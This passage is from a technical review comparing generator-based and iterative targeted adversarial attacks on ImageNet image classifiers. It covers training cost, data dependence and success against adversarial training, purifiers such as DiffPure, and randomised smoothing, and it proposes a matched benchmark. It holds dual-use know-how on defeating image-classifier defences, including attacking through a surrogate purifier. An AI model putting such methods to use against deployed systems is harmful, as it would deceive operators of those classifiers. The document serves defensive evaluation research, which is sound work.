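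*Dual-Flow* (2025), which introduces a newer multi-target attack, describes the overhead of training one generator per class as the main limit on the early generators. For each surrogate, covering all 1,000 ImageNet classes with TTP would take 1,000 generators and 2 billion surrogate passes. M3D takes ten hours per generator, so covering the same classes would take 10,000 hours, or more than a year, on one graphics processor.

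Storage is a smaller problem. *CAG* (2019) describes an early generator that handles all 1,000 classes in 222 megabytes, 192 of which hold the class representations. A separate network for each class would take about 30 gigabytes in total, which still fits easily on a laptop.

CGNC, the text-guided generator of Fang and colleagues, needs far less training than TTP. They cover the 1,000 classes with five networks, each handling 200. Their standard schedule is ten epochs on the ImageNet training set, which has about 1.28 million images, with two altered versions of each image. If they kept that schedule for the 200-class networks, each network took about 26 million passes and all five took 128 million, a sixteenth of TTP's total. A 300-step Logit attack would reach the same 128 million passes after attacking about 430,000 images, or 430 per class.

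The saving comes with lower success. The table shows CGNC's average targeted success on six unseen, undefended victim models. To make the single-class version, Fang and colleagues train the eight-class network further on one class, hiding random patches of the perturbation to limit overfitting.

| Classes per network | Inception-v3 surrogate (%) | ResNet-152 surrogate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.0 | 68.8 |
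| 8 | 52.8 | 58.4 |

Success falls further as each network covers more classes. In tests by Yang and colleagues with an Inception-v3 surrogate, C-GSP averaged 51.1% success when one network covered eight classes and 29.1% when 20 networks covered 50 each. Fang and colleagues report that five CGNC networks covering 200 classes each did about as well as those 20 C-GSP networks. CGNC's text guidance therefore lets one network cover four times as many classes at a similar success rate, but that rate is still well below what either generator achieves with eight classes.

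Yang and colleagues attribute the decline to a single generator's limited capacity. They also mention MAN, an older generator that covered all 1,000 classes with one network. Its inventors warned that so many classes made transfer difficult. GAKer, from *Any Target Can be Offense*, can target new classes without retraining, but much less successfully.

Epoch counts can be misleading when comparing training compute, because a TTP epoch covers 50,000 source images and a CGNC epoch about 1.28 million. Fang and colleagues estimate that the single-class version of CGNC saves more than 100 epochs for eight targets. Training eight TTP generators for 20 epochs each takes 160 epochs, while CGNC takes ten epochs of shared training and five more per class, or 50 in all.

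Training eight TTP generators takes 16 million surrogate passes. CGNC takes about 128 million if the extra training uses the same images and again alters two versions of each. By this count, CGNC needs eight times the computation even though it trains for a third as many epochs. It saves computation only when compared with single-target generators that train on similarly large datasets.

### Training images and knowledge of the victim

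TTP needs 1,300 pictures of each target class. Naseer and colleagues describe these pictures as unlabelled because the training does not use their labels, but someone still has to know that they show the target class. For 1,000 classes, TTP would need 1.3 million pictures, about as many as the ImageNet training set contains. C-GSP and CGNC, which train with cross-entropy, need no pictures of the target class. CGNC relies on CLIP, but an attacker can download CLIP already trained.

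The source images matter less than the target images. Naseer and colleagues replaced TTP's 50,000 ImageNet source images with paintings and got these targeted success rates from ResNet-50:

| Source images | DenseNet-121 (%) | VGG-19 (%) | ResNet-152 (%) | WideResNet-50-2 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet photographs | 81.6 | 78.2 | 80.6 | 78.3 |
| Paintings | 84.8 | 73.1 | 76.3 | 75.9 |

Paintings did about 2 points worse than photographs on average, but better on DenseNet-121. The target pictures still came from ImageNet, so this test did not entirely remove the victim's training data. Weng and colleagues trained generators on paintings with cross-entropy and no target pictures, and these also lost little.

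Fang and colleagues ran a harder test in which both the training images and the images under attack came from another collection, either MS-COCO, a set of everyday photographs, or a set of comic-book images. Attacks from ResNet-152 on VGG-16 succeeded less often, especially with comics, but CGNC still succeeded more often than C-GSP. Since the test changed both sets of images together, it doesn't show how much of the drop came from changing the training images.

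Liu and colleagues object that attacks trained on large datasets often use the victim's own training or test images, which a real attacker may not have. The criticism is reasonable for most generator tests, since the victims also learned from ImageNet. It also applies in part to iterative attacks, because the ResNet-50 surrogate learned from the same images as the victims, and every attack that uses it benefits from that shared training. The results with paintings suggest that this benefit comes more from the surrogate than from the generator's source images.

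Tuning an attack on the victim models can also give it an advantage. Liu and colleagues point out that iterative attacks often rely on feedback from the victims even when they need no training data. They tuned S4ST using only the surrogate, by checking whether images made with one transformation still fooled it after a different transformation. They say rescaling works because ordinary training routinely crops and resizes images, which teaches most classifiers to recognise objects at many sizes.

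In *On Transfer-based Universal Attacks in Pure Black-box Setting*, Jalwana, Akhtar and colleagues (2025) tried to measure the benefit of shared training data. They collected about 2 million images from Flickr and Google, and trained new surrogates on subsets with up to 25 classes and about 1,000 images per class. They then trained generators against groups of these surrogates and attacked ordinary ImageNet classifiers. For comparison, they repeated the attack with ImageNet-trained surrogates. The table shows how far the attacked classifiers' accuracy fell, in per cent.

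| Surrogates | ImageNet data, 1,000 classes | Separate data, 24 classes | Separate data, 14 classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNet-v3, DenseNet-121, ResNet-18 | 57.8 | 53.9 | 40.3 |
| MobileNet-v3, DenseNet-121, VGG-11, VGG-16 | 67.5 | 57.1 | 54.7 |
| MobileNet-v3, DenseNet-121, ResNet-18, ResNet-34 | 71.9 | 58.1 | 61.0 |

The attacks were 4 to 14 points more damaging with ImageNet surrogates than with 24-class surrogates. Jalwana and colleagues conclude that knowledge of the victim's data and classes makes attacks look stronger than they would be in practice. The effect of the data alone is unclear, because the ImageNet surrogates also had about 40 times as many classes. Going from 14 to 24 classes, with no ImageNet data in either case, changed the result by between −3 and +14 points.

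The experiment measured only whether the victim models made errors, and its generators turned random noise into perturbations without taking the image as input. It included no iterative attack, so it cannot show which family of attacks depends more on shared data. A direct test would be to train one surrogate on separately collected images of all 1,000 classes, then use it both to run the Logit attack and to train a TTP generator.

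## Adversarially trained models and input-transformation defences

TTP beats the Logit attack on every defended victim in the two papers that report results for both. In each paper, however, the Logit baseline was unusually weak on undefended victims, so these results don't show that generators are more effective against defences. Papers also call very different models "robust". At ε = 16, TTP's success against ResNet-50s with some form of robust training ranges from 87% to 0.6%. Nearly all targeted attacks of both families fail against the strongest defences, although one iterative attack got past several purifiers by including a similar purifier in its surrogate.

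### How the defences work

Some defences change how the classifier learns. Adversarial training, which also produced the slightly robust surrogates described earlier, looks for

min over θ of the average of [ max L(f(x + δ; θ), y) ], with ‖δ‖ ≤ r.

The inner maximum is over perturbations δ of a training image x with correct label y. L is the loss, θ the classifier's weights and r the training radius. The radius can limit the L2 length of δ, as it did for those surrogates, or the change to each pixel value (an L∞ limit), as ε does. Early versions found δ with a single gradient step, which takes less computation than a search over several steps but protects less well.

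Two other methods, AugMix and training on stylised images, use no attacked images. AugMix blends several randomly altered copies of each training image, mainly to help the classifier handle natural problems such as noise or poor focus.

Other defences clean the image before classification. JPEG compression discards fine detail, including some of the perturbation. A median blur replaces each pixel value with the median of its neighbourhood. NRP, a neural purifier from the same five researchers who built TTP, restores an attacked image so that its internal features resemble those of the original. HGD is a denoiser trained to make the classifier's high-level response to the cleaned image match its response to the original. DiffPure adds random noise to obscure the perturbation, then removes the noise with a diffusion model, a network trained to turn noise into realistic images.

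Randomised smoothing classifies many copies of an image, each with different random noise, and returns the most common answer. This guarantees that no perturbation below a certain L2 length can change the result, but it requires running the classifier many times per image.

Most of these defences also reduce accuracy on unaltered images. Naseer and colleagues measured this reduction for DenseNet-121, which normally classifies 74.7% of the ImageNet validation images correctly. NRP lowered that figure by 2.6 percentage points, JPEG compression at 50% quality by 5.7 and a 5 × 5 median blur by 13.4.

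### What papers call a robust model

Fang and colleagues tested CGNC on six "robust" models, but only two were adversarially trained, both older Inception-type networks trained with single-step attacks. The other four are ResNet-50s. One was trained on stylised images, one on a mixture of stylised and ordinary images, one on the same mixture with further fine-tuning, and one with AugMix.

Naseer and colleagues tested a wider range, including four ResNet-50s adversarially trained at different radii. The table gives TTP's targeted success rates with either an ordinary ResNet-50 or the four-ResNet ensemble as the surrogate. The L∞ radii are on a 0 to 255 scale, and the L2 radii assume pixel values from 0 to 1.

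| Training of the victim | Accuracy without attack (%) | One ResNet, ε = 16 (%) | Four ResNets, ε = 16 (%) | One ResNet, ε = 32 (%) | Four ResNets, ε = 32 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stylised and ordinary images | 74.59 | 87.40 | 92.96 | 91.27 | 94.15 |
| AugMix | 77.53 | 73.09 | 88.79 | 78.66 | 89.96 |
| Stylised images only | 60.18 | 30.17 | 57.75 | 41.52 | 70.70 |
| Adversarial, L2 radius 0.1 | 74.78 | 45.40 | 74.95 | 75.97 | 90.42 |
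| Adversarial, L2 radius 0.5 | 73.16 | 1.99 | 7.62 | 30.94 | 58.25 |
| Adversarial, L∞ radius 0.5 | 73.73 | 4.63 | 14.23 | 46.82 | 70.22 |
| Adversarial, L∞ radius 1 | 72.05 | 0.56 | 1.24 | 16.35 | 34.21 |

All seven victims have the same architecture as the single surrogate, on which TTP reaches 97.02%, so the differences come from training. Adversarial training with an L∞ radius of 1, a sixteenth of the attack's budget, brings TTP's success rate below 1% and lowers ordinary accuracy by about 4 points. Training on stylised images alone lowers accuracy by 16 points and still leaves TTP at 30%. Reported success against "robust" models could therefore be high or negligible, depending on which rows of this table a paper includes.

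Adversarial training offers no guarantee beyond the radius used in training, and its protection weakens quickly as the attack gets stronger. On the model trained at L∞ radius 0.5, doubling ε from 16 to 32 raised TTP's success rate about tenfold, while using four surrogates at ε = 16 raised it about threefold. Both changes together raised it to 70%. However, perturbations at ε = 32 are easier for a person to notice.

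The main table in Naseer and colleagues' paper compares TTP only with other generators. At L2 radius 0.1, GAP had a success rate of 23.41% and CDA 23.89%, and TTP roughly doubled both. At L∞ radius 1, all three stayed below 1%.

A smaller test in the supplement includes iterative and feature-level attacks, but not Logit. On the AugMix model at ε = 16, TTP reached 72.7%, multi-layer FDA 20.3% and Po+Trip 5.5%. On the model trained at L∞ radius 0.5, none of the iterative or feature-level attacks exceeded 0.6%. As in the undefended tests, these baselines probably stopped too early, so the results can't show how much of the gap is due to the defence.

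Naseer and colleagues also tested four input defences on VGG-19 and DenseNet-121: JPEG compression, a version of JPEG designed for neural networks, median blur and NRP. TTP beat GAP and CDA against all four. Ordinary JPEG gave the least protection. NRP gave the most up to ε = 16 but failed quickly at larger budgets, where median blur worked better. However, median blur also reduces accuracy on clean images the most. The test did not include iterative attacks.

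### Logit and the generators on Fang and colleagues' six models

Fang and colleagues come closer to a direct comparison. The table gives their targeted success rates with a ResNet-152 surrogate at ε = 16. The TTP column comes from the paper's separate table of generators trained for one target class.

| Victim | Logit (%) | SU (%) | C-GSP (%) | CGNC (%) | TTP (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3, adversarial | 1.15 | 2.12 | 14.60 | 22.21 | 27.99 |
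| Inception-ResNet-v2, adversarial | 1.18 | 1.20 | 16.01 | 26.71 | 26.08 |
| ResNet-50, stylised | 1.65 | 1.95 | 16.84 | 29.83 | 24.61 |
| ResNet-50, mixed | 6.70 | 7.53 | 60.30 | 79.80 | 72.47 |
| ResNet-50, mixed and fine-tuned | 15.46 | 21.14 | 65.51 | 84.05 | 74.51 |
| ResNet-50, AugMix | 5.93 | 6.95 | 42.88 | 63.75 | 70.96 |

The last three models hardly count as defended here, since C-GSP, CGNC and TTP all did better on each of them than on the average undefended victim in the same paper. This is probably because a ResNet-50 resembles the ResNet-152 surrogate more closely than an Inception or a VGG does.

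On the two adversarially trained victims, the generators outperform Logit by a factor of at least 12. But Logit's disputed baseline from this surrogate averages only 9.9% even on undefended victims. The table of defended models also suggests that something held Logit back. On the ResNet-50 with mixed training, the older random-resizing attack reached 8.50% and Logit reached 6.70%, whereas in other tests the logit loss with 300 steps is far stronger than the older attacks.

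Comparing the share of its success that each attack loses to the defence does not avoid this problem, because an attack that starts near zero can lose a larger share even if the defence affects it no more strongly than the others. Logit's average success on the two adversarially trained victims was 12% of its average on the undefended ones, compared with 38% for C-GSP, 42% for CGNC and 45% for TTP.

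A simple model can correct for this. Suppose an attack pushes different images towards the target by amounts that follow a bell curve, and the victim outputs the target when the push exceeds some threshold. A defence raises the threshold. To produce the rates above, the threshold must rise by about 1.0 standard deviation for Logit and by 0.8 to 0.9 for the three generators. If the rise for Logit had matched CGNC's, Logit would have reached about 1.4% instead of 1.2%.

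By this estimate, almost all of Logit's deficit on the adversarially trained models already existed on undefended ones. The same change would take Logit from its 48.2% average with a ResNet-50 surrogate to roughly 15%, about level with C-GSP in this table. That projection is rough because it combines different victims and targets, but it shows how much the comparison depends on the baseline. The generators' lead in this table is therefore poor evidence that they have a special advantage against adversarial training.

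The evidence is stronger for Inception-v3 surrogates, where several teams found similarly low success rates for Logit. On the two adversarially trained victims, Logit reached only 0.30% each, while C-GSP reached 20.41% and 18.04%, and CGNC reached 24.36% and 22.54%. An attacker who has only an Inception-v3 surrogate therefore has good reason to prefer these generators to Logit, whether or not the victim is adversarially trained.

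Fang and colleagues tested input cleaning only against generator-based attacks. The table gives the results for attacks from ResNet-152 on DenseNet-121, where CGNC reaches 85.66% without a defence.

| Cleaning method | C-GSP (%) | CGNC (%) |
|---|---|---|
| JPEG, quality 90 | 59.36 | 82.94 |
| JPEG, quality 70 | 53.03 | 77.38 |
| Median filter | 56.38 | 79.84 |
| Averaging filter | 47.55 | 69.25 |
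| Gaussian filter | 43.21 | 64.44 |

None of these filters stops CGNC. The Gaussian filter is the most effective, reducing CGNC's success rate by about a quarter. Generators could have an advantage here because broad patterns that resemble the target class may survive smoothing better than fine noise. But the Logit attack also smooths its gradients and randomly resizes the image, so its perturbations might survive too. Testing Logit against these defences would have taken little extra work.

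### The defence results in the 2026 benchmark

The benchmark by Wang and colleagues includes both iterative and generator-based attacks, and five defences. The table lists four iterative attacks, then three generators. OPS, an iterative attack designed for untargeted use, comes last because its results need separate treatment.

| Attack | Adversarial training (%) | HGD (%) | Randomised smoothing (%) | NRP (%) | DiffPure (%) |
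|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit | 0.1 | 32.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| Clean feature mixup | 0.2 | 54.2 | 0.0 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Everywhere | 0.2 | 56.3 | 0.0 | 2.1 | 0.2 |
| L2T | 0.2 | 86.8 | 0.0 | 2.7 | 2.9 |
| TTP | 0.2 | 57.8 | 0.3 | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| M3D | 0.2 | 80.2 | 0.4 | 3.5 | 1.7 |
| SIM | 0.1 | 30.3 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| OPS | 45.2 | 70.0 | 36.3 | 48.8 | 39.1 |

Leaving OPS aside, adversarial training and randomised smoothing stopped nearly all the adversarial images. A success rate of 0.2% is two images out of 1,000, so the differences in these columns are too small to rank the attacks. TTP and M3D did slightly better than Logit on NRP and DiffPure, but so did L2T. Excluding OPS, the highest success rate on NRP was 18.1%, for the ensemble attack SVRE.

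HGD gave little protection. All seven attacks above OPS did better against it than against the average undefended victim. In their earlier evaluation of untargeted attacks, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues warned that defences may overfit to attacks like those used to build them. This could explain HGD's weakness, since it is trained on attacked images. But the classifier behind the denoiser may also have been easy to attack.

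TTP beat Logit by 25 points on HGD, but the comparison is doubtful because the earlier concerns about this benchmark's Logit results, and about the generators' surrogate and targets, also apply here. Clean feature mixup and the everywhere attack were within 4 points of TTP on HGD.

The OPS row probably counts errors of any kind on the defended models. As a targeted success rate, its 45.2% on the adversarially trained model would be more than 200 times that of any other attack in the table, yet OPS reached only 13.0% on ViT, an undefended transformer. The 45.2% is consistent with the benchmark's untargeted tests, where a single gradient step made the adversarially trained model err on 40.0% of images and GRA, a much stronger attack, on 49.7%.

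The paper's formula for the success rate also counts every misclassification as a success, even though the benchmark covers targeted attacks. Most rows in the targeted tables can't follow that formula, because they show almost zero for adversarial training, where the formula would give something near 40%. The defence results for OPS most likely came from an untargeted run. They raise its published average over all 13 victims to 37.7%, level with clean feature mixup, whereas OPS averages 31.3% on the eight undefended models.

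### Surrogates that match the defence

All these tests used attacks built on ordinary surrogates, which may make adversarial training look stronger than it is. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum, 2026) compared nine untargeted attacks on 181 models. Its ImageNet tests used ε = 4 and either ordinary surrogates or defended ones from a public collection. The table gives the victims' average error rates, using the surrogate of median robustness for the defended case.

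| Victims | No attack (%) | Ordinary surrogate (%) | Defended surrogate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 68 undefended models | 24.22 | 57.43 | 32.38 |
| 17 defended models | 28.34 | 30.04 | 32.56 |

Matching the surrogate to the victim increased the damage to defended models from 1.7 to 4.2 points. When the attacker could choose the best attack as well as the surrogate, allowing defended surrogates multiplied the damage by 2.15 on ImageNet and by 3.73 on CIFAR-10, which has much smaller images. By that measure, earlier tests that used only ordinary surrogates considerably understated the threat, though the damage on ImageNet remained modest.

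The benefit of using the defended surrogate differed between the two families. The iterative attack VNI-FGSM raised the defended models' error rate by 1.7 points when it used an ordinary surrogate and by 8.1 points when it used the defended one. For the generator CDA, the increases were 0.7 and 0.9 points. For BIA, another generator, the change went from a 1.0-point increase to a slight decrease. These results suggest that iterative attacks make better use of defended surrogates, but they cover only two older generators and untargeted attacks with a small perturbation budget, so TTP may behave differently.

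An attacker also has to know or guess that the victim is defended. Against undefended victims, attacks made with the defended surrogate lost about three quarters of their effect. Fenaux and colleagues conclude that a defender can benefit from keeping the defence secret, but their game-theoretic analysis estimates that benefit on ImageNet at no more than 0.64 points for any one attack.

Most of the defended models' errors in these averages occurred without any attack. In *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by using 500 images that every compared model classified correctly before the attack. They also used a smaller budget, ε = 4, for their main untargeted tests, because large perturbations can cause errors simply by degrading the image.

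With these controls, a plain iterative attack from an ordinary ResNet-50 fooled an adversarially trained ResNet-50 on only 0.4% of images. Between adversarially trained models of different architectures, the same attack averaged 5.8%, and OPS, an attack designed for transfer, averaged 5.9%. The choice of surrogate therefore mattered more than the choice between these two attacks. At ε = 16, the average rose to 37.2% for the iterative attack and 48.5% for OPS, so adversarially trained models share weaknesses, at least for untargeted attacks.

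The paper's targeted tests on classifiers used only undefended victim models. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate and ε = 16, the best of seven attacks averaged 11.7% targeted success over three other architectures, and no other attack exceeded 1.6%. At ε = 4, the best reached 0.3%. Wang, Zheng and colleagues reasonably regard targeted success as a stricter sign of genuine transfer, but they stopped these attacks after 10 steps. At ε = 16, one attack reached the target on only 13.6% of images even on its own surrogate, so the low rates reflect early stopping as well as poor transfer.

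### Attacking through a purifier

The strongest targeted results on defended systems come from the same paper. Its PGDTransfer attack places a purifier, a fast diffusion model with three denoising steps, in front of the surrogate classifier and optimises the image through both. Because the purifier's output is random, the attack averages the gradient over five runs at each of its 40 steps. The attacker never uses the victim's purifier. The table gives targeted success at ε = 16.

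| Victim's purifier | Plain iterative attack (%) | PGDTransfer (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100.0 | 93.0 |
| 5 × 5 averaging filter | 3.2 | 93.2 |
| JPEG, quality 20 | 2.2 | 84.2 |
| DiffPure | 0.0 | 66.0 |
| ContrastDiff | 5.8 | 62.0 |
| SSNI | 1.2 | 96.6 |

ContrastDiff and SSNI, like DiffPure, clean images with diffusion models. The near-zero success rates on DiffPure in the 2026 benchmark therefore show that attacks which ignore the purifier usually fail, not that DiffPure is safe from targeted attacks. Adding a weak filter to the surrogate is not enough to fix this. In untargeted tests at ε = 4, PGDTransfer fooled the system with DiffPure on 63.6% of images when its surrogate used the diffusion purifier, and on 7.4% when the surrogate used an averaging filter.

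This task is easier than the usual transfer attack because every purifier, including the attacker's, is paired with the same ResNet-50 classifier, so only the purifier is unknown. Wang, Zheng and colleagues chose this setup to isolate the purifiers' shared weaknesses. The results therefore don't show how often the attack would succeed if the classifier were also unknown.

A generator could in principle train through a purifier too, but training would be slow. PGDTransfer takes 2.3 minutes per image for 200 passes, or about 0.7 seconds per pass. At that speed, TTP's 2 million training passes would take 16 days for one target class. A faster purifier or a shorter training schedule would reduce this. An attacker with very many images might still find the training worthwhile, but for a few hundred images the iterative attack would take much less time.

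Zhao, Zhang and colleagues found that DiffPure was also surprisingly vulnerable to untargeted attacks with smooth perturbations. In the 2026 benchmark, however, TTP and M3D reached their targets on fewer than 2% of images through DiffPure, although this weakness might favour generators such as TTP, which blurs its output during training. Smooth perturbations may be enough to cause an error but not to produce a chosen class.

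### The missing comparison

Fang and colleagues' tests and the 2026 benchmark each compare the Logit attack with TTP on the same defended models. The benchmark runs Logit for 300 steps, as did Fang and colleagues if they kept the usual step count. But neither uses a surrogate on which Logit performs as well as it did for its inventors. No published test appears to compare a well-functioning, converged Logit attack with TTP on defended models under matched conditions.

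Most of what such a test needs is already public. It could use the ordinary ResNet-50 surrogate, the ten released TTP generators and the 1,000 contest images, pairing each image with all ten targets at ε = 16. The victims could be the four adversarially trained ResNet-50s from Naseer and colleagues' table, along with defended models of other architectures. The Logit attack should run for at least 300 steps, with its success recorded along the way. Clean feature mixup with the everywhere scheme should be included because it beats TTP on undefended victims. Counting only images that every victim classifies correctly would exclude the victims' ordinary mistakes from the results.

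The L2 radius of 0.1 would be the most informative starting point because TTP reaches 45.40% there, so another attack could do clearly better or worse. At L∞ radius 1, both attacks would probably fail so often that a tie would mean little. At 10 milliseconds per pass, the Logit runs would take about eight hours on one graphics processor. The same altered images could then be tested against JPEG, NRP and DiffPure without further optimisation.

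A second round would give both attack families an adversarially trained surrogate and use a different defended model as the victim. This would require training ten new generators, which takes about 56 hours of surrogate passes plus the generators' own computation. The round would test whether the uneven gains that Fenaux and colleagues found for untargeted attacks extend to targeted ones. A third round could use ε = 8, with generators trained for that budget.
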